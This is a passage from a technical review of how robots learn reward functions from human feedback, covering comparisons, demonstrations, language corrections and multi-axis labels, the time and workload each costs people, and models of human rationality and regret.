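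In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot tells the person which features it is unsure about, so that the person can pay attention to them while watching. These explanations significantly improved the learned reward in the user study.

A neural reward model can also learn from the reasons for a preference. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road drives, with labels such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness" as reasons for preferring one drive. Their network predicts both the reward and the labels from the same hidden layer, so learning to predict the reasons changes the information available for predicting the reward.

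They also tested a penalty on large or rapidly changing rewards, which requires no input from the person. The table shows how often the resulting controllers reached the goal safely, for two weightings of the learned reward relative to the ordinary task reward.

| Added to the preference training | Success at weight 0.1 | Success at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
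| Penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Reasons and penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Adding reasons helped, but adding the penalty alone helped more. Three people who compared the drives without knowing which method had produced them reached a similar verdict. Part of what the reasons contribute may therefore be a general restraint on the network, which a designer can get without asking people for reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) explores another possible use of reasons, which is to stop a reward model from relying on spurious correlations.

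### Telling the robot what to change

With comparative language, a person watches one trajectory and says how it should change, for example "move farther from the pan". In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) first train the robot on pairs of trajectories and sentences that describe how they differ. The robot learns to represent a trajectory as a point φ in an abstract space and a sentence as a direction ψ. The sum φ + ψ represents an imaginary trajectory that follows the person's advice.

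The robot then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to treat the sentence as two kinds of comparison. The explicit comparison is that the improved trajectory is better than the one shown. The implicit comparison is that the requested change is better than the changes in a random sample of other sentences, since the person could have asked for something else, such as more speed. In simulation, the robot learned best from both together. But the implicit comparisons assume that the person chose among these alternatives, when they may never have thought about speed.

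Ten people taught a WidowX arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan, using 20 comparisons and 20 sentences. In a survey, they rated the language method 23.9% higher on average, and the trajectories it produced also received higher ratings over the course of teaching (p < 0.05). Giving feedback as a sentence, including typing it, took 11.3% less time than giving a comparison. People watched one video instead of two, so composing and typing must have used up much of the time they saved. Nine people called the language method time-efficient and one said the same of comparisons, but eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for the language method.

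The comparisons in this study were random pairs from a set of only 32 trajectories, and several were nearly identical. A method that selected better pairs would have been a stronger baseline. When Hirota and colleagues selected the trajectories for language feedback, survey scores were 8.3% higher than with random selection, but the improvement in trajectory ratings wasn't significant.

The time per answer also excludes the pretraining, which used several hundred recorded trajectories and sentences. Pretraining is meant to make words mean the same thing to the person and the robot, but in two simulated tasks the robot still matched about one in six held-out descriptions to the wrong direction of change. The robot can handle only objects included in its pretraining, and only one feature per sentence. A remark such as "be careful around that stove" is still too vague for it to interpret.

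### Freeform Preference Learning

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask annotators to compare the same two recordings several times, each time on a different axis, such as speed or hygiene. Annotators can name the axes themselves. The researchers argue that an overall preference forces people to merge considerations that conflict. If one robot plates toast with its gripper fingers and another uses the spatula but drops the toast, annotators may disagree about which is better, or answer differently from one day to the next, but they can still say without hesitation which was more hygienic.

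Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) has two stages. In the first, a vision-language model learns to score a recording on whichever axis its prompt names. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two recordings' scores on an axis into the probability that a person prefers one to the other on that axis.

Training sums the loss over all the labels for a pair, leaving out any axis on which the annotator judged the recordings equal. The same model is used for every axis, so what it learns about "speed" can carry over to "fast".

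In the second stage, the reward model scores all the recordings. A controller then learns to reproduce each recording from a prompt that includes its scores, so it learns which movements go with which scores. The operator then prompts the controller with high scores to get good behaviour. FPL never combines the axes into a single reward.

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on four tasks with a real Franka arm, with 20 attempts per method. Two of the baselines replaced the axes with a single overall preference, one using the same number of recording pairs as FPL and the other using roughly the same number of labels, which meant several times as many pairs. The last column gives results for a controller that copied demonstrations and successful attempts without using preferences.

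| Task | FPL | Overall preference, equal pairs | Overall preference, equal labels | Copying successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 94% | 64% | 77% | 65% |
| Plating toast | 70% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Folding shorts | 55% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 81% | 43% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 33% | 34% | 37% |

The paper's headline gain of 38 percentage points is the gap between FPL and copying successes. The overall-preference baselines are more relevant to whether simple answers can replace rich ones. Collecting several times as many overall preferences raised the average by only one point.

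The bowl task was unfair to these baselines, because a single score for overall quality gives the operator no way to specify a bowl. Without that task, FPL averages 73%, compared with 39% for equal labels and 40% for copying, so its advantage is still large.

FPL's advantage over equal labels varied between two simulated tasks. When the arm had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order, FPL succeeded 84% of the time and equal labels 79%, a difference within the margin of error. In the other task, the arm had to place a nut on a peg quickly, but it had seen only slow demonstrations for that peg and fast ones for another. Every preference method usually succeeded, but FPL took about 253 time steps and equal labels 392, because FPL combined the speed of the fast demonstrations with the target of the slow ones. The simulations used a fixed output for each axis instead of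 language, so they don't test whether the model understands people's words.

### Time per label and time per pair

For the toast task, 295 pairs yielded more than 1,477 labels under 41 names. Torne and colleagues report that annotators produced each label about 1.85 times as fast as a single overall preference. But each pair received about five labels, so at that rate labeling one pair took about 2.7 times as long as giving an overall preference. If an overall comparison takes 33 seconds, as in the earlier mug example, judging the same pair on five axes takes about a minute and a half.

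Where pairs had five labels, the equal-pairs baseline therefore used well under half of FPL's annotation time, and the equal-labels baseline used nearly twice FPL's time. FPL beat both, so extra human time can't explain its advantage. Annotation times were closest in the shorts task. Ten labels for each of 239 pairs would make 2,390, and Torne and colleagues considered that many separate comparisons too expensive. They collected 1,336, which at the reported speeds takes about 3% longer than FPL's labels. FPL folded the shorts in 11 of 20 attempts and the baseline in six. FPL did better, as expected, but 20 attempts are too few to be sure of the difference.

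### What the axes leave undecided

FPL's advantage may not come entirely from its richer labels, because FPL also gives its controller several scores, while the overall-preference baselines give theirs one. In the simulated container task, Torne and colleagues averaged FPL's axis scores and used the average to decide which recordings the controller should imitate most. Success fell to 18%, far below what overall preferences achieved. But that version also changed how the controller learned, so the result doesn't isolate the cause. A cleaner test would average the axis scores into one number and train the controller exactly as the overall-preference baselines do.

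The evidence for letting people choose their own axes is narrower than the method's name suggests. According to the paper's appendix, annotators wrote their own axes only for the toast task, and the researchers fixed them in advance for the other three real tasks. Three of the paper's authors also helped collect the preferences, and annotators outside the project may use words less consistently. On an axis called "damage", one person might choose the recording with less damage and another the one with more.

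FPL's labels also don't show which quality matters more to a person, which a plain comparison helps to settle. When one path is faster and another is gentler, annotators record both facts without deciding between them. The operator decides later by setting a target score for each axis, and Torne and colleagues list the difficulty of choosing those targets among the method's limitations. In the mug example, labels on separate axes would teach the robot to recognise a tilted cup and a path over the laptop, but it would still have to ask which of the two this person would rather put up with.

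## How much time and effort does each method ask of the person?

The total time a person spends depends on how long each answer takes as well as on the number of answers. Each answer can involve waiting for the robot to produce something, viewing it, deciding, and acting on the decision. Almost all the time in a demonstration is spent acting, while a comparison is mostly waiting and viewing. A rating requires viewing only one clip. A correction may take only a one-second push, but someone has to watch the arm until it goes wrong.

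### Where the minutes go

Bıyık and colleagues report 45 seconds per question in the DemPref user study, not counting the time to answer. At that rate, 30 questions take 22.5 minutes. The table adds the time for the other parts of 30 comparisons of 15-second mug trajectories, assuming a person takes four seconds to decide and one to click.

| Part | 45-second search, clips in turn | 3-second search, clips in turn | 3-second search, clips side by side |
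|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 22.5 min | 1.5 min | 1.5 min |
| Viewing | 15 min | 15 min | 7.5 min |
| Deciding | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Acting | 0.5 min | 0.5 min | 0.5 min |
| Total | 40 min | 19 min | 11.5 min |

Deciding and clicking take 2.5 minutes in every column. The faster search saves 21 minutes, and playing the clips side by side saves another 7.5 minutes, though the person then has to follow two arms at once. The robot could also search while the person watches. A comparison has only two possible answers, so the robot could prepare a next question for each.

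Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, measured the total time for people who tire easily. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal, then expressed preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them. A full set of pairwise comparisons would have required 153 answers. The researchers stopped participants after 30 minutes, when they had finished about 41, or one every 44 seconds. At that rate, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. A questionnaire about the same settings took 4 minutes 10 seconds. Saying or typing what they thought of the robot, which a language model then turned into rules, took 6 minutes 16 seconds.

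Participants rated comparisons as more burdensome than free comments on every NASA-TLX scale. The test put comparisons at a disadvantage, because the robot did not try to choose informative pairs and participants were rating half an hour of comparisons against six minutes of comments. But at 44 seconds each, even ten well-chosen comparisons would take more than seven minutes. Shankar and colleagues could not say which method produced the best robot behaviour, because nobody finished the comparisons.

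### Which kinds of answer people find hard

Researchers often assume that comparisons are easy for people and demonstrations are hard. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested this assumption with 144 online participants. Half taught a simulated lunar lander to touch down between two flags, and the other half captioned photographs. Each participant gave four kinds of answer, five times each, with similar controls and screens.

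| Name in the study | What the person did with the lander | Preference rank, lander | Preference rank, captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Flew it with the keyboard | 1 | 3 |
| Categorizing | Gave one video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting | Picked the better of two videos | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluating | Marked the best part of one video with a slider | 4 | 4 |

Evaluating did worst on nearly every measure. In both tasks, participants said it took the most mental effort and was the most frustrating and hardest to use, and they also took longest over it. Showing and Categorizing did best overall. With the lander, comparisons took longer than demonstrations or thumbs-up ratings, and participants were less confident in them.

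The poor result for Evaluating doesn't apply to every correction. Koppol and colleagues put corrections in that category, but they tested it by having people mark part of a video. A person pushing a robot arm away from a laptop doesn't have to find the exact start and end of the good part.

Koppol and colleagues also measured mental load indirectly, by asking participants to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions presumably meant that the main task was occupying them more. The results disagreed with participants' own reports. In the caption task, people reacted fastest during Evaluating, the activity they had rated the most demanding. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on it and so had more chances to respond to the circle. With the lander, reactions were slower during demonstrations than during thumbs-up ratings, perhaps partly because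 participants were already using the keyboard to fly. Neither reaction times nor self-reports measure effort precisely, and NASA-TLX has the same weakness because it also relies on self-reports.

Koppol and colleagues had expected answers to become harder as the number of possible responses grew. Demonstrations were an exception. People found them easy even though they could fly the lander along an enormous number of paths, probably because, the researchers write, people don't consider all those paths. This makes demonstrating easier for the person, but it is a problem for a robot that treats a demonstration as a choice among all of the paths.

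### How the controls change the cost of a demonstration

A lunar lander with a few keys is much easier to steer than the robot arm that participants in the DemPref study struggled to move. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) studied how much of that difficulty comes from the controls. Eight people taught a Franka arm three tasks in three ways: guiding the arm by hand, using a joystick, and making hand gestures that a sensor tracked. The robot then replayed each recording at least three times in the same layout, except for a few that were unsafe to repeat.

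| Task | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a peg in a bowl | 17 s, 88% success | 26 s, 99% success | 38 s, 93% success |
| Touching a point with a probe | 20 s, 83% success | 39 s, 80% success | 42 s, 72% success |
| Wrapping a cable | 24 s, 58% success | 65 s, 53% success | 75 s, 49% success |

The same cable-wrapping demonstration took about three times as long with gestures as by hand, and the gap is wider once failed attempts are counted. Dividing time by success rate gives roughly 41 seconds per usable recording by hand, two minutes with the joystick and two and a half with gestures. In the DemPref arm simulation, the second to fifth demonstrations saved time over comparisons only if each took less than about two minutes. The tasks differ, but the choice of controls alone could determine whether another demonstration is worth asking for.

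Workload followed a similar pattern, except that the joystick had the lowest physical demand. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the mental demand of guiding by hand at 1.7, compared with 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for gestures. Guiding by hand was also the least frustrating. The joystick was the most reliable method for the peg, which needs little rotation of the wrist. Everyone called guiding by hand the easiest, but two people preferred gestures for future use.

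Vanc and colleagues describe these ratings as exploratory. The averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people filled in the questionnaire. Guiding by hand was the easiest method here, but it requires a person who can reach the robot and move it safely. Many participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues couldn't have used it.

### Finding out what earlier teaching missed

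Even with good controls, people can't attend to everything at once. Someone guiding a robot that is carrying a mug of coffee near a laptop may keep the mug level every time, while its distance from the laptop varies between attempts. The robot can't infer from this whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the coffee.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this variation to find features that the person may have neglected. The method first simulates teachers who either pursue or ignore each feature, and records how much the feature varies in each case. The robot then works out which set of neglected features best explains the variation in the real demonstrations. A language model screens out features that are probably irrelevant, such as distance to an apple. Finally, the robot names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations.

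Twelve people tried this with a real Franka arm. In one condition the robot named the feature, in another it first showed its current behaviour, and in a third it only asked for demonstrations. The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature. Most of the benefit seems to have come from how the robot used the demonstrations, because naming a feature let it assume which one the person was attending to. When the researchers applied that assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Although people had a clearer idea of what to show, workload was about the same throughout, at 26 to 28 out of 100, and so was the time per demonstration, at 15 to 17 seconds.

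### Asking smarter questions

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the same researchers replace the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot starts with a belief about the weights based on the demonstrations, approximates it with a Gaussian, and then edits it feature by feature:

| Feature | Most likely weight | How firmly the robot holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Taught well | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
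| Neglected | None | Not at all: the prior is flat |
| Irrelevant | Zero | More firmly the more often a language model calls it irrelevant |

Merker and colleagues call the result an informed prior. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so choosing questions by ordinary information gain yields pairs of trajectories that differ in those features, without any special selection rule.

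The robot also tells the person what to look at, for example by saying that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop and asking them to focus on that. It then interprets the answer with a separate rationality coefficient for each feature:

P(person picks A | w) = exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(A)) / [exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(A)) + exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(B))]

βᵢ keeps its usual value for the features named in the explanation. It is zero for all the others, so the robot assumes that they had no influence on the choice. Without an explanation, every feature has the same βᵢ.

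Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a cup past a laptop and a person, and another carrying a utensil past a stove. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. Averaged over 20 combinations, the informed prior earned 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene. Marking only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the improvement came from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly implied about the neglected relevant features.

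If the robot wrongly decides that the person neglected a feature they had taught well, it discards good evidence and starts from a worse position. In simulations where the teacher had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions with explanations and then declined. The answers kept raising the weight on the named feature but gave no information about how to balance it against the others. Because the weight vector has a maximum length, the other weights had to shrink.

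### Twelve people answering the questions

In the user study, 12 people answered comparison questions about a simulated arm carrying coffee. Each person tried all four combinations of prior (ordinary or informed) and explanation (with or without), and answered ten questions on each of two tasks per combination.

The informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and using both improved it more than expected from their separate gains. Explanations also cut the person's overall workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100 and made the questions easier to answer. The informed prior left workload unchanged, so the robot learned more from the same effort.

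Explanations helped real people more than simulated ones. In simulation, adding them to the ordinary prior made the results worse in the long run, but in the study with real people it improved the reward after ten questions. This is probably because a simulated person weighs every feature correctly even without an explanation, while a real person watching two arms move past a laptop may not notice the difference that matters.

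But participants didn't significantly prefer the explained versions. One was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest, and another liked balancing all of them. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the explanation as the robot settles each feature, but they haven't yet tested when to do so.

The study tested the questions under favourable conditions. A simulated teacher had given the earlier demonstrations, and the researchers told the robot which feature that teacher had neglected. They also told participants the four objectives, showed them three good trajectories, and measured how well the robot recovered the researchers' reward. Someone at home would be teaching their own preferences, and the robot would have to work out for itself which feature they had neglected. In a separate test, a real Franka arm carried a knife through a kitchen. When earlier teaching had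 neglected a cat, the informed prior kept the blade further from the cat than standard active learning did.

### Are comparisons less work than demonstrations?

To see whether comparisons were less work than demonstrations, Merker and colleagues compared the workload scores from their explained comparisons with those from the explained demonstrations in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Each group had 12 people.

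| NASA-TLX score, 0 to 100 | Comparisons | Demonstrations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

The demonstration paper gives the overall figure as 25.6, after a statistical adjustment. Physical demand is one of six equally weighted scales, so its 28-point gap accounts for about two thirds of the overall gap.

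Groups this small are enough to detect a difference as large as the one in physical demand, but not to establish that the other kinds of effort are equal. The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval for the overall gap of roughly −4 to 18 points, so comparisons could be slightly more work than demonstrations or much less. With this much variation between people, the true gap would have to be about 15 points for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

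Part of the problem is that people use the scale differently. One person's 20 may be another's 35, which adds noise to comparisons between groups. A drop of about seven points was statistically significant when the same 12 people rated comparisons with and without explanations, but a gap of almost the same size between the two groups was not.

The groups also did different amounts of work. One answered 20 comparisons on a screen before each workload rating, and the other gave six demonstrations on a real arm after three for practice. Six 17-second demonstrations take under two minutes, while 20 comparisons of 15-second clips, played side by side, would take five minutes to watch. The demonstrations could therefore have been more tiring per minute and still have finished sooner. Without an explanation, comparisons scored about 25 for workload, nearly the same as demonstrations with one. Comparisons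 clearly take less physical effort than demonstrations, but the evidence that they reduce any other kind of effort depends on telling people what to look at.

### Questions that show what the robot has learned

People also spend time answering questions after the robot has learned enough, because they can't tell that it has. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) starts from the observation that people infer what a robot has learned from the questions it asks. If the robot shows two paths that both tip the mug, the person may conclude that it hasn't learned to keep the mug level, even if the question is only about the laptop.

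Habibian and colleagues model this inference. The robot summarises what it has learned as z, the average and the spread of each feature across the trajectories it currently considers best. It assumes that the person guesses z from the last few questions, with

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

where μ and σ are the average and the spread of the features in the trajectories on show. A feature that differs between the two trajectories looks unsettled, and one that stays the same looks settled. The robot then picks the question with the highest value of

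information gain + λ × (probability the person gives to the true z)

At λ = 0 this is ordinary information gain. With a very large λ, the robot chooses questions only to reveal what it knows, and those questions can teach it nothing. For example, two paths that both swing between high and low show that the robot is unsure about height, but if their average height is the same, the answer won't resolve that uncertainty. In simulation, a robot that chose questions only to reveal what it knew learned about as slowly as one that asked random questions.

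A moderate λ sacrificed almost no information. With a linear reward, only the differences between two trajectories affect the answer. A pair of level mugs at different distances from the laptop is therefore as informative as a pair of tipped mugs at those same distances, so the robot can show the level ones. As the robot learns, each further answer adds less information, so the second term gradually has more influence on which pair it shows.

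Ten people taught a Fetch arm three tasks with each method, answering eight questions each time. They found the combined questions easier than purely informative ones and saw no significant difference in the behaviour the robot learned. Ten others taught it to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought the robot was ready, up to 12 questions. With purely informative questions, they never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all 12. With the combined questions, they stopped after about six, although the robot had usually learned enough after two to four.

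At 38 seconds per question (second column of the first table), asking six fewer questions saves nearly four minutes. A robot that used a stopping rule and announced that it had finished might save as much, but Habibian and colleagues didn't test one. Their approach has the advantage that the person can see why it is reasonable to stop.

### Does less effort mean better answers?

An overloaded person is more likely to make mistakes, so easier questions should produce more reliable answers. Some evidence is consistent with this. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, explanations reduced workload and improved the reward. *CRED* (2026), which introduces another way of generating comparisons, reports a median workload of 1.83, against 2.67 and 2.33 for two alternatives, and more accurate rewards in most of the tests. Neither result shows that people answered better because they were less tired, since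 the changes that made the questions easier could also have made the answers more informative.

Easier methods can also give less detailed feedback. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), 11 people gave feedback while a robot arm pressed against their arm or abdomen. Describing the contact was significantly less demanding than using controls for its magnitude, and ten people preferred it. *PrioriTouch* describes this as trading precision for ease. That trade is reasonable if the robot needs only a rough preference, but less so if it has to know how hard it may press.

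Prompting people for feedback can produce more ratings but make them less informative. In an experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, 44 people sorted crates in virtual reality while a humanoid robot made deliveries, and they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether it kept enough distance from others. One group was asked for a rating after every third crate the robot took away, while the other could give one at any time. The prompted group gave more ratings, 9.2 per person against 5.2, with no clear difference in workload. However, 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the others, and they were a worse guide to how safe people later said they had felt.

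Prompting yields more answers per unit of effort than voluntary feedback, but it missed much of the information the robot needed. People who chose when to give feedback could respond when something bothered them, whereas the prompts arrived just as the robot had completed a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. When feedback is voluntary, however, people may never give any. Coroiu and colleagues had to exclude four of their original 48 participants for that reason.

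## What must the robot assume about how people answer?

A robot that took every prompted thumbs-up in Coroiu and colleagues' experiment as approval would have drawn false conclusions from honest answers. The usual model of the person, noisy-rational choice, assumes that the robot knows how reliable people are, that they compare the total reward of the options, and that they are reporting a preference and not trying to teach. With corrections, robots often also assume that people step in promptly, and with several people, that they all want the same thing. (Whether people attend to every feature is a separate problem, which Merker and colleagues' explanations address.)

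### How reliable is the person?

Many methods set the rationality coefficient β to a fixed value, often 1, for every person and every kind of feedback. In the mug example, β determines how much one mistake lowers the robot's belief in the true hypothesis. Suppose the person cares only about the laptop but mistakenly picks the path over the keyboard. The robot's belief in the true hypothesis falls from 0.50 to 0.27 at β = 1, and to 0.05 at β = 3. If the robot asks the same question again, a correct answer would restore the belief to 0.50 in both cases.

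The table shows what happens if the robot repeats the question until one hypothesis reaches 0.95.

| Person's true β | Robot's assumed β | Average number of answers | Chance of settling on the wrong hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.9 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.01% |

A robot that underestimates β needs roughly two extra questions, while one that overestimates it is wrong more than five times as often as it predicts.

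*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found the same asymmetry in a simulated 10-by-10 gridworld where the reward depends on the colour of each square. The robot learned from five demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. A robot that assumed β = 1 did far worse than one that knew the true value when the simulated person was much noisier than assumed, but the assumption did little harm when the person was more reliable.

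The paper also explains the asymmetry with short proofs. If a person makes a mistake, the probability of their choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β × the reward they gave up). Raising β therefore exponentially reduces the support that the choice gives to the true reward. A higher β also concentrates the robot's belief on fewer rewards, which makes it more confident whether or not it is right.

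A further proof, meant to show that a low β is safe with a person who chooses perfectly, is flawed. It claims that the true reward remains a best fit at any β, but it omits the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim doesn't hold in general. Someone with weights of 0.8 on clearance and 0.6 on uprightness would correctly pick the path that avoids the laptop. At β = 1, that choice has a probability of 0.55 under their true weights and 0.73 under weights of 1 on clearance and 0 on uprightness, so the wrong weights fit better. The simulations therefore support erring on the low side more than this proof does.

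Calibrating β is better than guessing it. The robot gives the person a known reward, such as "only spills matter", asks for feedback based on it, and finds the β that makes that feedback most likely. If the two paths in each question differ by 1 in reward and the person gets 15 out of 20 right, the best fit is β = ln(15/5) ≈ 1.1. With only twenty such answers, any value from about 0.1 to 2.1 is plausible. In the gridworld, though, the robot did about as well with five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards as it would have if it had known the true β.

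### When mistakes follow a pattern

The noisy-rational formula treats mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones. The gridworld experiments simulated three biases:

- **Myopia:** the person gives too little weight to later rewards.
- **Extremal bias:** the person judges an experience mostly by its most intense moment.
- **Optimism:** the person overestimates the chance of good outcomes. (The simulations also covered pessimism, its opposite.)

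For demonstrations, fitting β reduced the damage from myopia and extremal bias, even though the formula describes neither. When simulated people had both biases, a robot that assumed β = 1 lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. It lost 11% with a fitted β and 5% with an exact model of the biases. A lower β keeps the robot from inferring too much from biased choices, though it doesn't correct the biases.

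Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best-fitting β varied from reward to reward, whereas with myopia it was about the same for every reward, so a value calibrated on one reward worked for another. When the optimism was strong, no combination of reward and β described the person's behaviour well.

Asking a different kind of question may work better than changing β. Optimism distorts how people expect their actions to turn out, which affects the demonstrations they plan. It shouldn't affect how they compare two finished trajectories, because they can already see both outcomes. Myopia can distort comparisons as well as demonstrations. Fitting β also helped with myopic comparisons but made little difference to myopic emergency stops.

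### Unreliable people and the choice of question

In the three-path example, the robot learned more from a demonstration than from a comparison because the person made no mistakes. When the person is unreliable, it can learn more from the comparison. Suppose someone cares about only one of the mug task's four objectives, and the robot doesn't know which. The arm has 24 possible paths. Four of them each satisfy a different objective, and the other 20 satisfy none. A path earns a reward of 1 if it satisfies the objective the person cares about.

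| | Demonstration | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| β = 3 | 0.66 bits | 0.36 bits |

At β = 1, the person demonstrates one of the 20 uninformative paths 78% of the time. A comparison leaves those paths out of the options. At β = 3, the person usually demonstrates an informative path. A demonstration can reveal any of the four objectives, while a comparison tests only two.

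The gridworld simulations showed the same reversal, even when both kinds of feedback had equal β. This is a reason to doubt Bıyık and colleagues' advice to always begin with demonstrations. A wrong β can also lead the robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. When simulated people gave poor demonstrations but very reliable comparisons, much of the benefit of knowing the true β came from choosing better questions. When the robot overestimated everyone's reliability, the benefit came more from interpreting the answers correctly.

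Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, with a marker that moved six squares a second and kept sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key. For each reward, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four. Compared with assuming β = 1, this improved the rewards learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001).

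The study had only seven people, too few to show how much β varies in general. Fitting each β also took 20 pieces of feedback, and the robot used it to interpret only five. That effort is worthwhile only if the same value stays valid for later tasks. People also had to answer according to a reward that wasn't their own, and the paper leaves open how best to estimate β without asking this of them.

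### Do people judge the outcome or the decisions?

Even with a well-calibrated β, the robot must still assume what makes people prefer one option to another. The usual assumption is that people judge options by their total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge each option by how far it falls short of the best possible decisions.

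Suppose the reward is −1 for every second until the mug reaches the table, and the arm starts four seconds away. In one clip, the arm moves towards the table for two seconds, and in another it moves away for two seconds. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose between them at random, although most people would surely prefer the first.

The alternative model scores each clip by its regret:

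regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

V is the most reward the arm could still collect from a given position. (Regret here is a difference, though Wilde and colleagues used the word for a ratio of costs.) The first clip has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, because the arm did the best it could. The second has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4, because the arm ends up six seconds from the table. Replacing reward with negative regret in the choice formula gives the first clip a 0.98 probability of being chosen.

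The two models agree if both trajectories start in the same place, run to the end of the task and don't involve chance. The choice of model therefore doesn't affect comparisons of complete mug paths from the same starting point. The difference matters for short clips like the ones Christiano and colleagues used to train neural reward models.

It also matters when luck plays a part. If an arm swings a full mug quickly past the laptop and happens not to spill, the decision was still poor despite the good outcome. The full regret model compares the expected result of each action with that of the best action, so a lucky gamble still counts against the robot. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the outcome or the decision, depending on their training and how the robot asks.

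Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching online workers the rewards of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, then collecting 1,812 preferences between short clips from 50 of them. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the person's actual answer. Both models therefore leave a lot unexplained, although part of the loss comes from people who had no preference.

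The small difference in prediction still affected learning. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model. With 180 or more, both models led to it every time. The researchers had collected some of the pairs only to help the total-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

More answers can't always correct for a wrong model of how people answer. If the robot adds 2 to the reward for every second, the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so comparing them can't reveal the change. But the reward per second goes from −1 to +1, so the arm now does best by never putting the mug down. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best behaviour, while unlimited comparisons based on total reward sometimes don't.

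The regret model is harder to use, because the robot has to work out the best achievable reward from each position under every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues approximate this using a set of controllers prepared in advance. The robot must also assume that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the robot assumes they judge by total reward. The score the robot learns for each step is then the step's negative regret, which is 0 for the best move and −2 for each second spent moving away from the table. A robot that picks the highest-scoring move would still do well at this table. But the scores depend on where the table was during training, so if someone moves it, they may keep sending the arm to the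 old spot, even though the original rule of −1 per second until the mug arrives still applies.

### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to bring people's answers closer to the model instead of adapting the model to people. They used the same delivery game and told everyone the true reward. The table shows whether each method shifted people's answers towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

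| Method | People per group | Towards total reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's total reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

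Showing people the figures works only if the computer already knows the reward, so it can't help a robot that is still learning one. Training is more realistic, but the regret training didn't carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret training tired people out, since those who received it reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on total reward. There was also less room for improvement, because in the new game untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than the answers of people trained on total reward fitted the total-reward model.

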